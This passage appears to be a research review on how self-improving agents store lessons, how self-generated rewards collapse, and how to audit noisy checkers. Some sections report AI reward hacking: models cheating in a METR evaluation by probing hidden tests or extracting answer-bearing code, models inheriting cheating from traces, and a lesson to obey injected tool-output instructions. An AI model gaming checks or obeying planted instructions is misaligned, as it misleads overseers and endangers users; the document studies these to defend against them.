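An agent can also try to disprove a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first studied an agent without this check. The agent wrote a free-form lesson after each task, and they compared its performance with and without the lesson on related tasks, on tasks that looked similar but required something different, and on tasks it had solved before. Many lessons improved performance on the related tasks but reduced it on the similar-looking ones. Broad lessons that didn't specify when they applied did the most harm. Errors still accumulated when only the lessons that improved performance on the original task were kept.

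Their system therefore writes each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do, what result to expect, and which checker can confirm that result. It then applies the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks and stores it only if it meets all three conditions:

| Test tasks | Number | Condition for storage |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks on which the lesson should help | 8 | average score rises by at least 3 points |
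| Tasks chosen to make the lesson fail | 16 | it fails on at most 5% |
| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | average loss is at most 1 point |

The second set contains tasks at the edge of the lesson's scope, tasks just outside it, tasks the agent has already solved, and decoys that resemble the target tasks but need different behaviour. The lesson fails on a task if the score drops or the expected result doesn't appear. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so with these numbers a single failure blocks storage.

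In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 improved the related tasks by enough but were too risky to store. On average, these 101 lessons failed on 22.8% of the tasks chosen to break them and lowered performance by 4.9 points on tasks the agent could already solve. An agent that judged lessons only by their benefit on related tasks would have stored at least 205, including the 101 that Tang and colleagues rejected for the harm they did elsewhere.

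The system can sometimes fix a faulty lesson by narrowing its scope. In one case, an agent working with a calendar app learned to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This lesson raised scores on related tasks by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 tasks chosen to break it, because some such requests were to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The system then restricted the lesson to requests that explicitly ask for a new time and match exactly one event. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the failures dropped to zero and the loss on solved tasks fell from 2.7 points to 0.8, so the system stored the narrower lesson.

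Narrowing a lesson works only if some condition separates the cases where it helps from those where it fails. Another agent learned to obey urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. The lesson helped on several related tasks but failed on 5 of 16, including attacks that planted malicious instructions in the output. No simple condition separated the safe cases from the attacks, so the system rejected the lesson.

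The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the table, a stored lesson counts as harmful if it made results worse on held-out tasks.

| Version | AppWorld success | Harmful share of stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No narrowing | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| No tests on solved tasks | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| A language model decides instead of checkers | 74.1% | 9.4% |
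| No tasks chosen to break the lesson | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Free-form lessons without stated conditions | 72.9% | 11.3% |

Without narrowing, success fell by 3.4 points while the share of harmful lessons hardly rose. That makes sense because the system then rejects overly broad lessons instead of repairing them, so it loses their benefits.

Comparisons with other memory systems are harder to interpret because the main results mix different language models. When both systems used DeepSeek-V3.1, the full system averaged 78.8% on AppWorld and the strongest alternative, which keeps revising a written playbook, averaged 68.2%. With GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of website tasks, the full system led the best alternative by only 2.5 points (39.2% to 36.7%).

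Sixteen tasks are also too few to establish a failure rate below 5%. A lesson that fails on 10% of tasks would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the system would need 59 tasks without a failure. The researchers prove a guarantee for a stricter test based on confidence bounds, but their experiments used the simpler one. The reported failure rates are hard to reconcile. A lesson that passes all 16 tasks has a measured rate of zero, yet stored lessons averaged 1.3% in the run with 380 candidates and 5.0% in the main results, so these averages must come from other tests or settings.

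The test also requires a lot of computation. For each candidate lesson, the agent attempts 40 tasks both with and without it. The system can propose three candidates after one task, so it may need 240 attempts to learn from a single experience. This is practical only where automatic checkers and many similar tasks are available.

### Storing rival conclusions

A lesson can also be wrong because the agent settled on one explanation too early. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that times out several times. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed and stops calling the service. If the service was only limiting requests temporarily, the agent never finds out, because it no longer makes the calls that would prove the conclusion wrong.

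Their system stores several possible conclusions with a confidence score for each. When a new observation supports a conclusion, the score changes as follows, up to a maximum of 0.99:

new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

Suppose the agent concludes that "the service has failed" with a confidence of 0.7. Another timeout, counted as evidence with a strength of 0.5, raises that confidence to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If an error message then points to a request limit, the agent stores the request limit as a second conclusion with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, and its confidence in the first drops to 0.25. The agent sees both conclusions the next time it considers using the service, so it has a reason to try again.

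The scores are not calibrated probabilities, because a language model estimates the strength of each piece of evidence and the scores for rival conclusions don't have to add up to 1. The formula also treats every observation as independent, so five timeouts in one minute would raise the first conclusion's score to about 0.98, even though they probably have a single cause. One contradictory observation cuts a score to 0.25, regardless of how much evidence supported the conclusion.

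On ALFWorld, the system averaged 59.9% with half of the available memory data, compared with 54.0% for the best alternative, ReadAgent, and 22.4% without memory. With all the data, its score rose from 58.6% to 63.6% in familiar rooms but fell from 61.2% to 53.8% in new ones, just below ReadAgent's 54.5%. Liao and colleagues suggest that the additional entries fitted the agent too closely to the rooms it had already seen. LoCoMo tests recall of long conversations, which involves memory for facts more than lessons about how to act. The system's average score on it was 1.4 points above the best alternative with GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 points above it with GPT-4o.

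It is less clear how much of this comes from storing uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the rival conclusions with single ones, success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. But ReadAgent and Mem0, another existing memory system, reached 54.0% and 39.8%, and the researchers say such systems also store single conclusions, so the reduced version was probably weak for other reasons too. When they hid only the confidence scores from the agent, success fell to 51.8%, and this eight-point loss is a more plausible estimate of the scores' value.

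In the test most relevant to wrong lessons, the researchers planted false conclusions in memory and then supplied a mix of valid and misleading observations. Their system corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory that stored single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average to do so.

### Rules or records

Abstractions are useful. The correct skills in Wang and colleagues' small test and Fang and colleagues' stored tips both raised success on AppWorld. Even Anti-Persistence relies on abstraction, since its advantage over plain traces comes from the guidance it derives. The disagreement is about whether to store that guidance.

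Storing rules did not save model calls in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although one argument for storing them is that an agent can write a rule once and reuse it thousands of times. Averaging their nine settings gives 9.3 calls per task for temporary guidance, 9.5 for plain traces and 10.2 for stored abstractions. The differences are small, and the number of calls is an imperfect measure because it leaves out how much text the model reads in each call, and an agent that gives up early also makes few calls. Llama with both kinds of memory made only 1.2 calls per task on ScienceWorld and solved 7% of the tasks.

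The stronger argument for keeping only records is that an agent can reinterpret a record when the next task is different, whereas a rule leaves out the details needed to tell where it stops applying. A test with vetted rules supports this to some extent. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before storing it, which raised the success rate of abstraction memory on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for either result.

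That result doesn't rule out storing rules that have passed a harder test. GPT-5.5 judged the skills without trying them out, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful lessons was more than twice as high when a language model decided as when checkers did. Nobody has yet added lessons that passed Tang and colleagues' tests to a system that otherwise keeps only traces. For now, the evidence favours always keeping the traces and storing a rule only when the agent can try it on many tasks, including some where it shouldn't apply.

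Both approaches depend on the recorded outcomes. If a checker accepts a wrong program, Anti-Persistence counts its trace as a success and derives advice from it. Tang and colleagues' test would also pass a lesson that exploits the checker if the same checker scores the test tasks.

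## How noise produces false confidence

Noise can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. It can also lead developers, or the loop itself, to accept improvements that never happened. The first risk is greatest when the model supplies its own labels, because more consistent answers can then increase its reward even if they are wrong.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Some self-improvement loops have no reference answers. A common substitute is to have the model answer each question several times and treat its most frequent answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method relies on self-consistency, the observation that a model's frequent answers are more likely to be right than its rare ones.

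Suppose a question asks for the second-largest distinct number in 4, 9, 9, 7, and the model answers 9 in nine of 16 attempts, 7 in five and 4 in two. The correct answer is 7, but a majority vote rewards only the nine attempts that answer 9. The true-positive rate is therefore 0, the false-positive rate is 9 ÷ 11 and Youden's J is −0.82. When the most common answer is right, J is 1. A majority vote is thus either a perfect checker or a harmful one, depending on the question. Its wrong labels are always active, because the vote can only select an answer the model has given.

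Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per question. They trained it separately on three sets of maths problems and tested it on three others. With two of the training sets, the model's best test accuracy matched what it reached with true labels. The third and hardest set, DAPO, has about 17,000 competition problems. With this set, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels, and then fell sharply.

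The model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy for all three training sets. Part of that gain may not be real learning, because Wu and colleagues found that this model had memorised many problems from two of the three tests.

The training reward jumped to nearly its maximum just as test accuracy collapsed, so it gave no warning of the failure. The researchers read the outputs and found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A majority vote treats the model's most common answer as correct, so a model that always gives the same answer earns full reward.

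### Why the most common answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the vote does to a single question. If the model trains on one round of votes until it has nothing more to gain, the share of attempts that give the most common answer changes as follows:

new share = share × e^(1/β) ÷ (share × e^(1/β) + 1 − share)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1.

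Real training takes one small step per round, so each round moves only part of the way. The derivation also assumes that the most common answer never changes and that training on other questions has no effect.

An experiment on single problems fits the formula fairly well. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident outputs. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct.

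However, training on a majority vote seems able to teach a model to solve problems that it usually gets wrong, which it could not do if training only strengthened existing preferences. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

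*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on whole batches of questions. Each update adds up the pushes from every question in the batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on the model's output for the question it came from. Wrong votes matter only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

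The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the update under various rewards with its direction under correct rewards. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. The table shows estimates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for the random choice of questions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
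|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| The model's confidence alone | not applicable | 0.90 |

Random flips left the direction unchanged, while the same number of flips chosen by a shared rule nearly destroyed it. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that mistakes spread in their small multiplication network when many problems shared them. The wrong votes were specific to their questions and mostly cancelled out. A reward for confidence does somewhat worse because it favours the same kind of response on every question.

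Majority voting gave a cosine close to 1 on all five models tested. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the combined update would still raise the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of those questions.

The comparison has to leave out an important group of questions, those on which every attempt is wrong, because the correct rewards are then all 0 and give no update to compare with. The training run still included these questions. On them, the vote rewards the most common wrong answer, so training reinforces it.

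Training with votes also led to lower accuracy than training with correct rewards, even after only 20 steps. On MATH-500, votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 points, compared with 26 for correct rewards. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct rewards. Voting mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, and did much less to make that answer correct.

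### How agreement turns into collapse

Errors don't cancel when the same wrong answer wins the majority vote on many questions. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes came to give the answer "0" even after correct working. Once "0" has won on enough questions, the rewards for it all push the model in the same direction, and based on Wilson and colleagues' account, the answer should then spread. This is an inference, because their run ended before any such collapse, but over the nine steps where they compared errors between updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would have.

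He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, but they failed in different ways:

| What the reward favours | How the outputs failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | accuracy declined gradually |
| Strong preferences about each next token (self-certainty) | accuracy declined gradually |
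| High probability of the whole response | responses became very short |
| Low uncertainty, measured in two ways | text became repetitive |

A reward based on the probability of the whole response favours short responses, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. A reward for low average uncertainty favours repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In both cases the model becomes more confident without getting better at the task.

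The researchers conclude that collapse is inevitable. With their most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps. But in one of their comparisons, more than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate to the end of the run for a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, remained stable on maths problems with majority voting. The other models it tested failed during long training, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty. The stable models might have collapsed too in longer runs.

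### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Training on very few problems can prevent collapse. He et al. trained a model by majority vote for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. It even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of questions soon gives the same answer to each one every time. All rewards are then 1, and the updates stop. The model now gives wrong answers to those questions with full confidence, but it got there without needing a general trick such as always answering "0". When new questions keep arriving, only a general trick guarantees that the model's answers to each question agree.

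They also tried three remedies on larger sets:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set with true labels. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took the votes from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Collapse didn't occur within three passes through the data, even when they identified easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself.

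Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct update. A model can't change fixed labels by drifting towards one answer, but it also can't correct them when it learns to solve a question. Stopping early has the clearest advantage because it uses information from outside the loop.

### Overconfidence after training on correct rewards

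A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One measure of confidence is the share of repeated attempts that agree on an answer. At the start of Wilson and colleagues' runs, this share was 9 points higher than the model's accuracy. The gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained with correct rewards.

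Even correct rewards can damage calibration, because a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions of a certain type, and that answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.6. Training therefore favours giving the same answer every time, even though that answer is right for only 60% of the questions.

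Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards does harm calibration. They had the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a penalty from its reward:

reward = correctness − (correctness − stated confidence)²

One method penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the answer's correctness, scored as 1 or 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 when the model states 100% confidence and 0.24, the lowest possible average, when it states 60%. The method improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

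The penalty can't correct a faulty checker, however, because it compares the stated confidence with the checker's verdict. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer with a 10% chance of being right then has a 27% chance of being accepted, so stating 27% confidence minimises the penalty. If the checker always accepts a particular wrong answer, stating 100% confidence minimises the penalty.

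### The best of twenty useless changes

Developers can become overconfident even if the model doesn't. Suppose a self-improving agent succeeds at half of its tasks. It tries 20 changes to its instructions, none of which has any effect, and tests each version on 100 tasks. If every attempt is like a coin toss, a version's score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average through luck alone. That version's expected score on new tasks is still 50%.

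James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on how organisations choose between options. Each of the 20 scores is an unbiased estimate of its version's quality. But the agent selects the version with the highest score, and a high score is more likely to contain good luck than bad luck. The selected version therefore tends to be worse than its score indicates, even though it was measured correctly.

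The size of the false gain depends on how many versions the agent tries and how many tasks it uses to test each one:

| Useless changes tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks each | 500 tasks each | 2,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 55.6% | 52.8% |

Ordinary significance tests fail here unless they account for the number of changes tried. A single useless change scores 59% or more only about 4% of the time, so a score that high would normally count as good evidence that the change works. When the agent tries 20 useless changes, at least one reaches 59% about 60% of the time.

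These figures apply to tasks on which each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the agent instead succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, its scores on a fixed set of tasks vary less, and the expected best of 20 scores is about 55.6%.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before choosing, by combining each one with a prior expectation of how much options of that kind differ. Suppose the real effects of the changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each of 20 changes is tested on 100 tasks, the one that scores best appears to gain about 10 points, but its expected real gain is only 1.4. The adjustment depends on an accurate prior, so a developer who expects effects larger than the real ones will still believe too much of the apparent gain.

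Wrong rewards make the problem worse. Suppose one of the 20 changes does raise the success rate, from 50% to 60%. With correct rewards, it gets the highest score about 56% of the time. Flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks the expected measured difference from 10 points to 4, and the change then gets the highest score only about 18% of the time.

### Reusing the validation set

Developers usually compare versions on a validation set, which is a group of tasks kept out of training. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why repeated use makes its scores unreliable. The usual statistical guarantees assume that developers chose the versions without looking at the validation results. When each result influences what they try next, later versions start to fit chance patterns in those particular tasks.

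In an extreme example, an agent makes 100 complete sets of random guesses on a validation set of 100 yes-or-no questions. The best set has an expected score of about 62%. The agent can score higher by keeping every set that scored above 50% and answering each question by a majority vote among them. Each of these sets is right slightly more than half the time on the validation questions, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 72%. On new questions, the agent would still be right half the time.

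The agent saw only total scores, not the answers to individual questions. But each score revealed a little about the answers, and the agent combined what it had learned.

Dwork and colleagues propose limiting how much each test reveals. Their procedure compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the validation set. It reports only the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it reports the validation score with random noise added. This lets a developer reuse the validation set many more times, but not indefinitely.

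Testing on new tasks removes the selection error but not any fault in the checker, so a version that exploits that fault will still appear to have passed a fair test.

### How a loop builds on a false gain

In every round, a self-improvement loop picks the change with the highest score and starts the next round from it. Suppose an agent's real success rate is 50%, and the loop tests 20 useless changes per round on 100 tasks. The highest score so far averages 59% after one round, 62.5% after five and 63.7% after ten. The curve looks like normal progress that is gradually slowing down, even though the agent has not improved.

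The agent can even get worse while every round looks successful. Suppose each change lowers the real success rate by 1 point, and the loop retests the current version at the start of each round. In the first round, the current version scores 50% on average, and the best of 20 changes scores about 58%. The loop keeps that change and measures a similar gain of about 8 points in each later round. After ten rounds, the real success rate has fallen to 40%.

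False gains also influence what the loop tries next. If it concludes that longer instructions helped, it may propose even longer ones.

### Memory agents under repeated tests

The examples so far use invented numbers. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable the reported gains of real agents are. It studied two systems that write lessons into a text memory after each task. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures. The agents used GPT-5-mini to work on websites, and the researchers ran each experiment three times. They gave the memory systems the benchmark's own scores instead of a language model's verdict, which earlier studies had used.

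On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with the ReasoningBank memory. Based on the measured standard deviations, the difference between one run with memory and one without would vary by about 4 points from chance alone. A developer who ran each version once could easily mistake a useless memory for a good one, or the reverse.

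Across all the groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. A loop can amplify small differences because an early success or failure changes what the agent stores and therefore what it does later. But three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. The pattern was also weaker with other models, where ReasoningBank increased variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Large differences between runs are well established, but it is less certain that memory usually increases them.

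The average gains were small. On WebArena, the main benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 23% of the time. With six runs instead of three, that probability fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% threshold.

### What happened when the task order changed

Benchmarks normally present their tasks in a fixed order, and Ye and colleagues noticed that WebArena starts with easier ones. Without memory, the agent succeeded at about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of some later ones. The order doesn't affect an agent without memory, which treats each task separately, but an agent with memory can learn from early successes before it reaches the hard tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with two random orders.

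| Benchmark and memory system | No memory | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

When the WebArena tasks came in random order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points over an agent with no memory became an average loss of about 4.5. The other two models also fell below their no-memory scores in the one random order tested, by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1 point for Gemini-2.5-Pro. But on VisualWebArena, whose tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in random order.

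The researchers read part of the agents' memories to find out what had gone wrong. Some lessons recommended programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. In one task, the agent correctly reported that a user had spent $0.00 on a certain date, but the checker scored the answer as a failure because it did not match the string "0". The agent then stored a lesson about looking for purchases under other accounts. This false negative came from the benchmark, so even the official scores were not free of errors.

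The agent learned another lesson from a task it got right. When a map website failed to load a route, the agent calculated the straight-line distance between the two places and estimated the driving time from it. The task was only to determine whether the drive took less than an hour, and the estimate was good enough to give the right answer. The agent stored the method and used it again on other tasks. The earlier this lesson appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it later, which may be one reason the runs differed so much.

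Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer more information, including the scoring rules, error messages from the website and a warning against unsupported actions. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random order and from 50.7% to 51.8% in the second. Both rates were still below the 54.8% achieved without memory, so unclear instructions explain only part of the loss.

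### One evaluation, three different scores

Repeated runs can reduce random variation, but they don't settle what should count as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code designed to reveal hidden tests or by extracting source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

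| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's attempts were the same in all three cases. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability.

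Because this was an evaluation, the choice of rule changed the published estimate but not the model's weights. In a training loop, the same choice would determine the rewards.

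## Checking, repairing and selecting training pairs

More data can make up for random errors, but checking the data often takes fewer resources. Extra pairs from the same checker don't fix systematic errors, so the developer has to find those errors and correct their source. Training only on clean pairs also has drawbacks, because filtering changes which tasks and kinds of reasoning the model is trained on.

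### What to record with each pair

A developer can re-examine a reward later only if the log records how the checker assigned it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls correctness a "versioned verifier contract", meaning that a label is right or wrong relative to one version of one checker. It recommends reporting the routine that extracts the final answer, the checker's version, the filtering rule and the checker's known faults. For traces with tool calls, it adds details such as package versions, tool outputs and the time limit. The time limit can change the label, because a program that fails under a ten-second limit may pass under a longer one.

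In a self-improvement loop, it also helps to record the model version, the full prompt and any stored lessons in the input. The developer can then find every reward that depended on a test that later proves faulty, and every trace that a wrong lesson may have influenced.

The origin of each task also matters for evaluation. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traces training sets back to their sources to remove benchmark problems that have leaked into the training data.

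### Estimating the two error rates

A reviewer needs separate random samples of accepted and rejected traces. Suppose the log holds 1,000 attempts, each at a different task, and the reviewer re-checks 100 traces of each kind without seeing their rewards:

| | In the log | Errors in a sample of 100 | Estimate for the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 15 are wrong | 340 right, 60 wrong |
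| Rejected | 600 | 5 are right | 30 right, 570 wrong |

The false-positive rate is 60 ÷ (60 + 570), or 9.5%, and the false-negative rate is 30 ÷ (340 + 30), or 8.1%. Youden's J is therefore about 0.82. The 15% in the first sample is the share of accepted traces that were wrong, so using it as the false-positive rate in a correction formula would give the wrong result. With samples of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, which puts the false-positive rate between about 6% and 14%.

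A reviewer learns less from several attempts at one task than from the same number spread over different tasks, because checking errors cluster by task. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight attempts at the same task. At that correlation, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that 800 attempts, eight at each of 100 tasks, give about as much information as one attempt at each of 170 tasks.

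If the designer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, the reviewer has to read the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined a model trained only on valid solutions to artificial school maths problems. On problems that needed 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers had invalid reasoning. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Checking only the answers would have missed all of these cases, and checking the reasoning only on short problems would have missed nearly all of them.

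### What a sample without errors proves

If a log has an error rate e, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random traces is (1 − e)^100, which is just under 5% when e is 3%. So a reviewer who finds no errors in 100 traces can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. Zhu and Kang bounded the errors of their judging model this way. For n traces with no errors, the bound is about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free traces, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error in 100 traces raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

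The calculation assumes that the reviewer planned to draw only one sample. If a reviewer instead adjusts the checker after every error and draws new samples until one comes out clean, the clean result is more likely to be due to luck. If the adjustments achieve nothing and the true error rate stays at 3%, at least one of five samples will still be free of errors about 22% of the time. Zhu and Kang went through two rounds, so their bound is slightly less certain than it looks. Drawing a fresh final sample after all changes to the checker avoids the problem.

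The bound also applies only to traces like those in the sample, and training changes the traces. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model writing them became stronger. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### Why a low error rate can hide a systematic error

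In the earlier worked example, one type of wrong answer eventually took over because the checker always accepted it. At the start, this type made up 0.6% of accepted attempts, so a random sample of 100 had a 54% chance of containing none. Even a reviewer who found one would probably have recorded a 1% error rate and investigated no further.

Small shares like this can matter in real training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which six models were first trained on another model's traces, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the traces by true reward removed the inherited cheating.

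A reviewer should sort the errors by what they have in common, such as the task, answer format, opening words or checker version, because errors that share a trigger can teach the model a false pattern, while errors with unrelated causes behave much like random noise. It also helps to submit answers to the checker that are certainly wrong, including blank replies and stock phrases, because a random sample of early traces may contain none. The reviewer can also look for features that become more common as the reward rises.

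Concentrated errors take less work to repair. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Zhang's audit of MBPP tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the predicted false positives.

### Repairing, down-weighting and quarantining

Repair is the best option when someone can establish the right reward. The developer corrects the reference answer or the tests, then rescores all stored attempts at that task. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60.

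When the errors are random and only their rate is known, the developer can give the affected pairs less weight. Suppose there are 1,000 clean pairs and 1,000 pairs from a checker with a J of 0.4, and about half of the attempts succeed. If all 2,000 count equally, they are about as useful as 980 clean pairs for detecting a difference between two strategies, which is slightly worse than using the clean pairs alone. If each noisy pair counts 0.4 times as much as a clean one, the full set is as useful as 1,160 clean pairs. In GRPO, the developer has to apply the weight after normalising the rewards, or the normalisation will cancel it.

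Giving suspect pairs less weight doesn't fix a systematic error, because the answers that exploit it still earn the highest average reward. A safer option is to quarantine the pairs, storing them but keeping them out of training until the checker is fixed. They can then serve as test cases for the new version. If an agent has memory, the quarantine should include traces it produced while following a faulty lesson, so that it doesn't derive the lesson from them again.

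### When checking costs less than collecting more

Let c be the cost of one pair, including the computation needed to train on it, and v the cost of a check that removes any error from its reward. Under random error, one clean pair is worth 1/J² unchecked pairs. Checking every pair therefore pays if

(c + v) ÷ c < 1 ÷ J²

| Rewards flipped | J | Checking pays if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.23c |
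| 10% | 0.8 | 0.56c |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8c |
| 30% | 0.4 | 5.25c |
| 40% | 0.2 | 24c |

Having a person check a short maths answer will usually cost far more than these limits allow, because the answer costs almost nothing to generate. Rerunning the tests on a coding attempt that took an hour of computation may cost far less than the limits.

The formula assumes that a check removes every error. If the check only raises J from 0.4 to 0.8, one checked pair replaces four unchecked ones instead of 6.25, and the limit falls from 5.25c to 3c.

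It also assumes that errors leave the variance of the rewards unchanged, which is far from true on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, on tasks with a 5% success rate. Training then takes about four times as many unchecked pairs as clean ones, rather than the 1.6 times predicted from the checker's J of 0.8, so checking every pair is worthwhile up to a v of about 3c. Checking only the accepted attempts is better still. They make up 14% of the total, and removing the false positives among them cuts the amount of data needed by a factor of 3.5, so it is worthwhile as long as v is less than about 18c.

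One check can also cover many pairs. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, the model made a group of attempts each time it returned to a problem, and one review of the problem's tests would have covered every attempt. If a model makes ten attempts on each of ten passes, for example, one review covers 100 pairs.

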